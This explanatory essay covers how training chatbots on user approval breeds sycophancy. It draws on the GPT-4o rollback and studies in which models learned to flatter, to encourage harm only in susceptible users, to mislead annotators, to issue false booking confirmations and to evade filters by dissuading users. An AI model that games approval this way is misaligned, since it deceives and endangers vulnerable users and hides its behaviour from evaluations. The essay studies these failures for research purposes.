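On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

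The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It initially concluded that this change and others, including changes to memory and newer training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown.

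OpenAI's tests failed for a related reason. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Such trials track ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on users' approval had favoured sycophancy, the trial was likely to favour it too.

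OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it recognised the problem. This suggests that users can recognise flattery, though their immediate ratings may not show it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, similarly attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

### Learning which users to flatter

Simulations that Williams and colleagues published the year before had shown that this could go much further. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated model.

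In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and continued to treat everyone else properly.

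Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement. Of these users, 90% approve of such encouragement and 30% approve of sound advice. Of the other users, 10% approve of harmful encouragement and 80% approve of sound advice. If the model gives everyone sound advice, users approve 79.0% of the time. If it gives harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users, approval rises to 80.2%. The overall gain is tiny, but approval triples in conversations with susceptible users, so training strongly reinforces harmful encouragement in those conversations.

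The model identified susceptible users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers used a different cue. A model could learn in the same way which users are vegan and want a different recipe. The ratings taught the model something about these users' reactions that it had not been using before, which made it more dangerous.

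Standard tests would probably have missed the problem, because scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not change after training on the therapy conversations in which 2% of users were susceptible. The researchers also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. But they had instructed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but doesn't measure how common they are.

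Later work with real users found milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that people attached to about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages. They used it, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart-based reward model a small weight in training raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

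The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Over-optimising for hearts also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so the model had probably learned to imitate those endings rather than to write responses that deserved more hearts. The paper's results show that helpfulness and safety scores both fell, contrary to the claim in its introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. The study confirms that rewarding approval can distort a model's behaviour towards real people, but it does not confirm that models single out susceptible users.

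### Longer conversations and praise

Developers can reward continued use instead of approval, on the theory that people leave bad conversations. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a message, such as whether the user would reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and a classifier selected one.

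Crowdworkers compared the selected messages with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The second column of the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the selected messages won minus the percentage they lost. A language model identified the controversial and unfriendly messages, and agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

| What the classifier predicted | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly |
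|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary messages) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user will reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply will have at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply will be joyful, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting chatbot messages for whether people replied at all made controversial messages more common without making the chatbot better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that such messages may provoke people into replying once more. Selecting for replies that were both joyful and long halved the share of controversial messages, from 17% to 8.5%, and people still preferred the selected messages to the ordinary ones.

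The combined signal also has drawbacks. Insincere messages rose slightly, from 20.0% to 22.5%, and Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. BlenderBot is far weaker than current chatbots, so the percentages are of historical interest. The comparison still shows that two signals taken from the same conversations can change a model's behavior in opposite ways.

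Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues compared user messages that led to praise with messages that led to complaints and with a random sample, using two datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. In both, software rated the messages that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for fulfilling an inappropriate request instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of the messages that led to praise were jailbreaking attempts, in which the user encouraged the model to continue with something harmful.

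This is partly because many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test models. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than those in the random sample, perhaps because users were thanking the model for solving a hard problem. A developer can't interpret "great job" without considering what the user had asked for.

Liu and colleagues also trained small models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. Trained on the LMSYS data, Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench. Mistral-7B, trained on the WildChat data, improved on both tests. Each run used praise and complaints together, so the results don't show which of them lowered Vicuna-7B's WildBench score.

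### Better essays and lower ratings

People may also give poor ratings to something that improves their work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft Research in which 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with help from GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half had extra panels with questions about the brief's purpose and readers, followed by choices about its analysis and structure. The others had only a chat window beside their document. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

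The panels improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, or 0.29 standard deviations. People who used them also wrote second briefs that were 0.21 standard deviations better. Yet they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the first task more demanding. If Microsoft had chosen between the two versions by helpfulness ratings, it would have rejected the one that produced better work.

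GPT-5.4 scored the briefs and agreed only moderately with human raters. But people who rated 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage, 0.44 points for the first task. They saw the original formatting, which the researchers had removed for GPT-5.4, so presentation may explain some of the difference. The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but its size is uncertain, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

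The low ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. People with the panels spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for the others, and someone who wanted a decent draft quickly could reasonably call that less helpful. The ratings probably reflected effort as well as results. Participants also couldn't compare their brief with the one they would have written without the panels, so they could notice the extra effort more easily than the benefit.

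Some of the benefit came later. In the second task, people who had used the panels gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work into steps more often. Their prompts scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the others. A clearer prompt gives the model information it might otherwise get only from a complaint. Three days later, 64.6% of those who had used the panels could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 45.6% of the others. Only about half the participants answered the follow-up survey, so the effect on memory could be anywhere from small to large.

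### When people judge worse than the model

On some tasks, people know less than the model whose answers they are judging. The user who receives a false booking confirmation, for example, hasn't seen the error message that the assistant saw. Williams and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues (2024), in a different paper from their work on coherent labels, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. People can also misjudge their own results. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

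A person who is less accurate than a model can still provide information. Suppose the model identifies the better of two answers 90% of the time, the person does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right about 79% of the time. The person's choice therefore adds about 0.04 bits of information to the model's. But if the developer replaces the model's label with the person's, label accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

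Asking more people could correct the model if their mistakes were independent. When three such people all choose the answer the model rejected, that answer is right about 59% of the time. But if the model's confident tone has fooled all three, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and asking a hundred more people won't help.

It is hard to tell when a model has become a better judge than people, because the test can't depend on the model or on the people it is supposed to surpass. Label-free training outperformed crowdsourced labels on one set of comparisons, but the test relied on majority votes by people. The better judge can also differ between parts of the same answer. A user may not know whether a database command is safe, but only they know which accounts they wanted to delete.

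### Possible remedies

**Delayed outcomes.** After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. The plan assumes that the company can measure satisfaction, trace it to particular answers and treat it as a sign of benefit. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than emoji reactions are.

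Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose half of all users normally return, and better answers raise the share to 51%. A developer would need about 20,000 users of each version to put this difference two standard errors above zero. For a ten-point difference in immediate ratings, about 200 users of each version would be enough.

Users may also return without having benefited. At Meta, users who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but people who already liked chatbots may have done more of both. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy made people more willing to return. More specific outcomes avoid this problem, such as whether the flight was actually booked or whether a student who used AI for homework later passed an exam without it. But someone has to collect this information, and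 many people never answer a follow-up.

Expert judges may notice problems that users overlook, as some of OpenAI's testers apparently did. Relying on them assumes that they have the relevant knowledge and that the company listens to them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns of this kind even when user trials look good. But an expert doesn't know what a particular user wanted, so replacing users with experts would discard the part of the feedback that a model is least able to infer.

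A developer could instead help ordinary judges by showing them more evidence. Anyone who saw the booking log would recognise the false confirmation. This works only if the evidence is accurate and independent of the answer. If the assistant that lied about the booking also summarised the log, the judge would be no better informed. Extra evidence is also less useful against flattery, because a person may have all the facts and still prefer to hear that they were right.

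Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training. The filter caught much of the bad advice in the therapy conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

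The researchers also mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, which made the problem harder to detect. At Meta, filtering out feedback that penalised justified refusals helped only marginally. Filtering assumes that another model can recognise the harm from the transcript, which is plausible for praise of an obvious jailbreak but much less so for a subtle attempt to change someone's mind.

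**Weighting by reliability.** If judges make independent errors and each is right with a known probability p, the best way to combine their votes on two equally likely answers is to give each vote the weight

ln(p/(1 − p)).

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets zero. The annotator who picks the worse answer 84% of the time gets −1.66, which reverses the choice.

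The difficulty is finding p. Pang and colleagues checked their crowdworkers by including known answers for 10% of the questions, but a chatbot can't easily insert test questions into a private conversation. A developer could measure how often each user agrees with the majority, but then vegans' feedback on pasta recipes would get a low weight because they correctly reported their own diet. Setting weights by the subject of the feedback as well as by the person would be safer. A user's statement that they are vegan deserves nearly full weight, but their approval of a database command deserves much less than the result of running it on a copy of the data.
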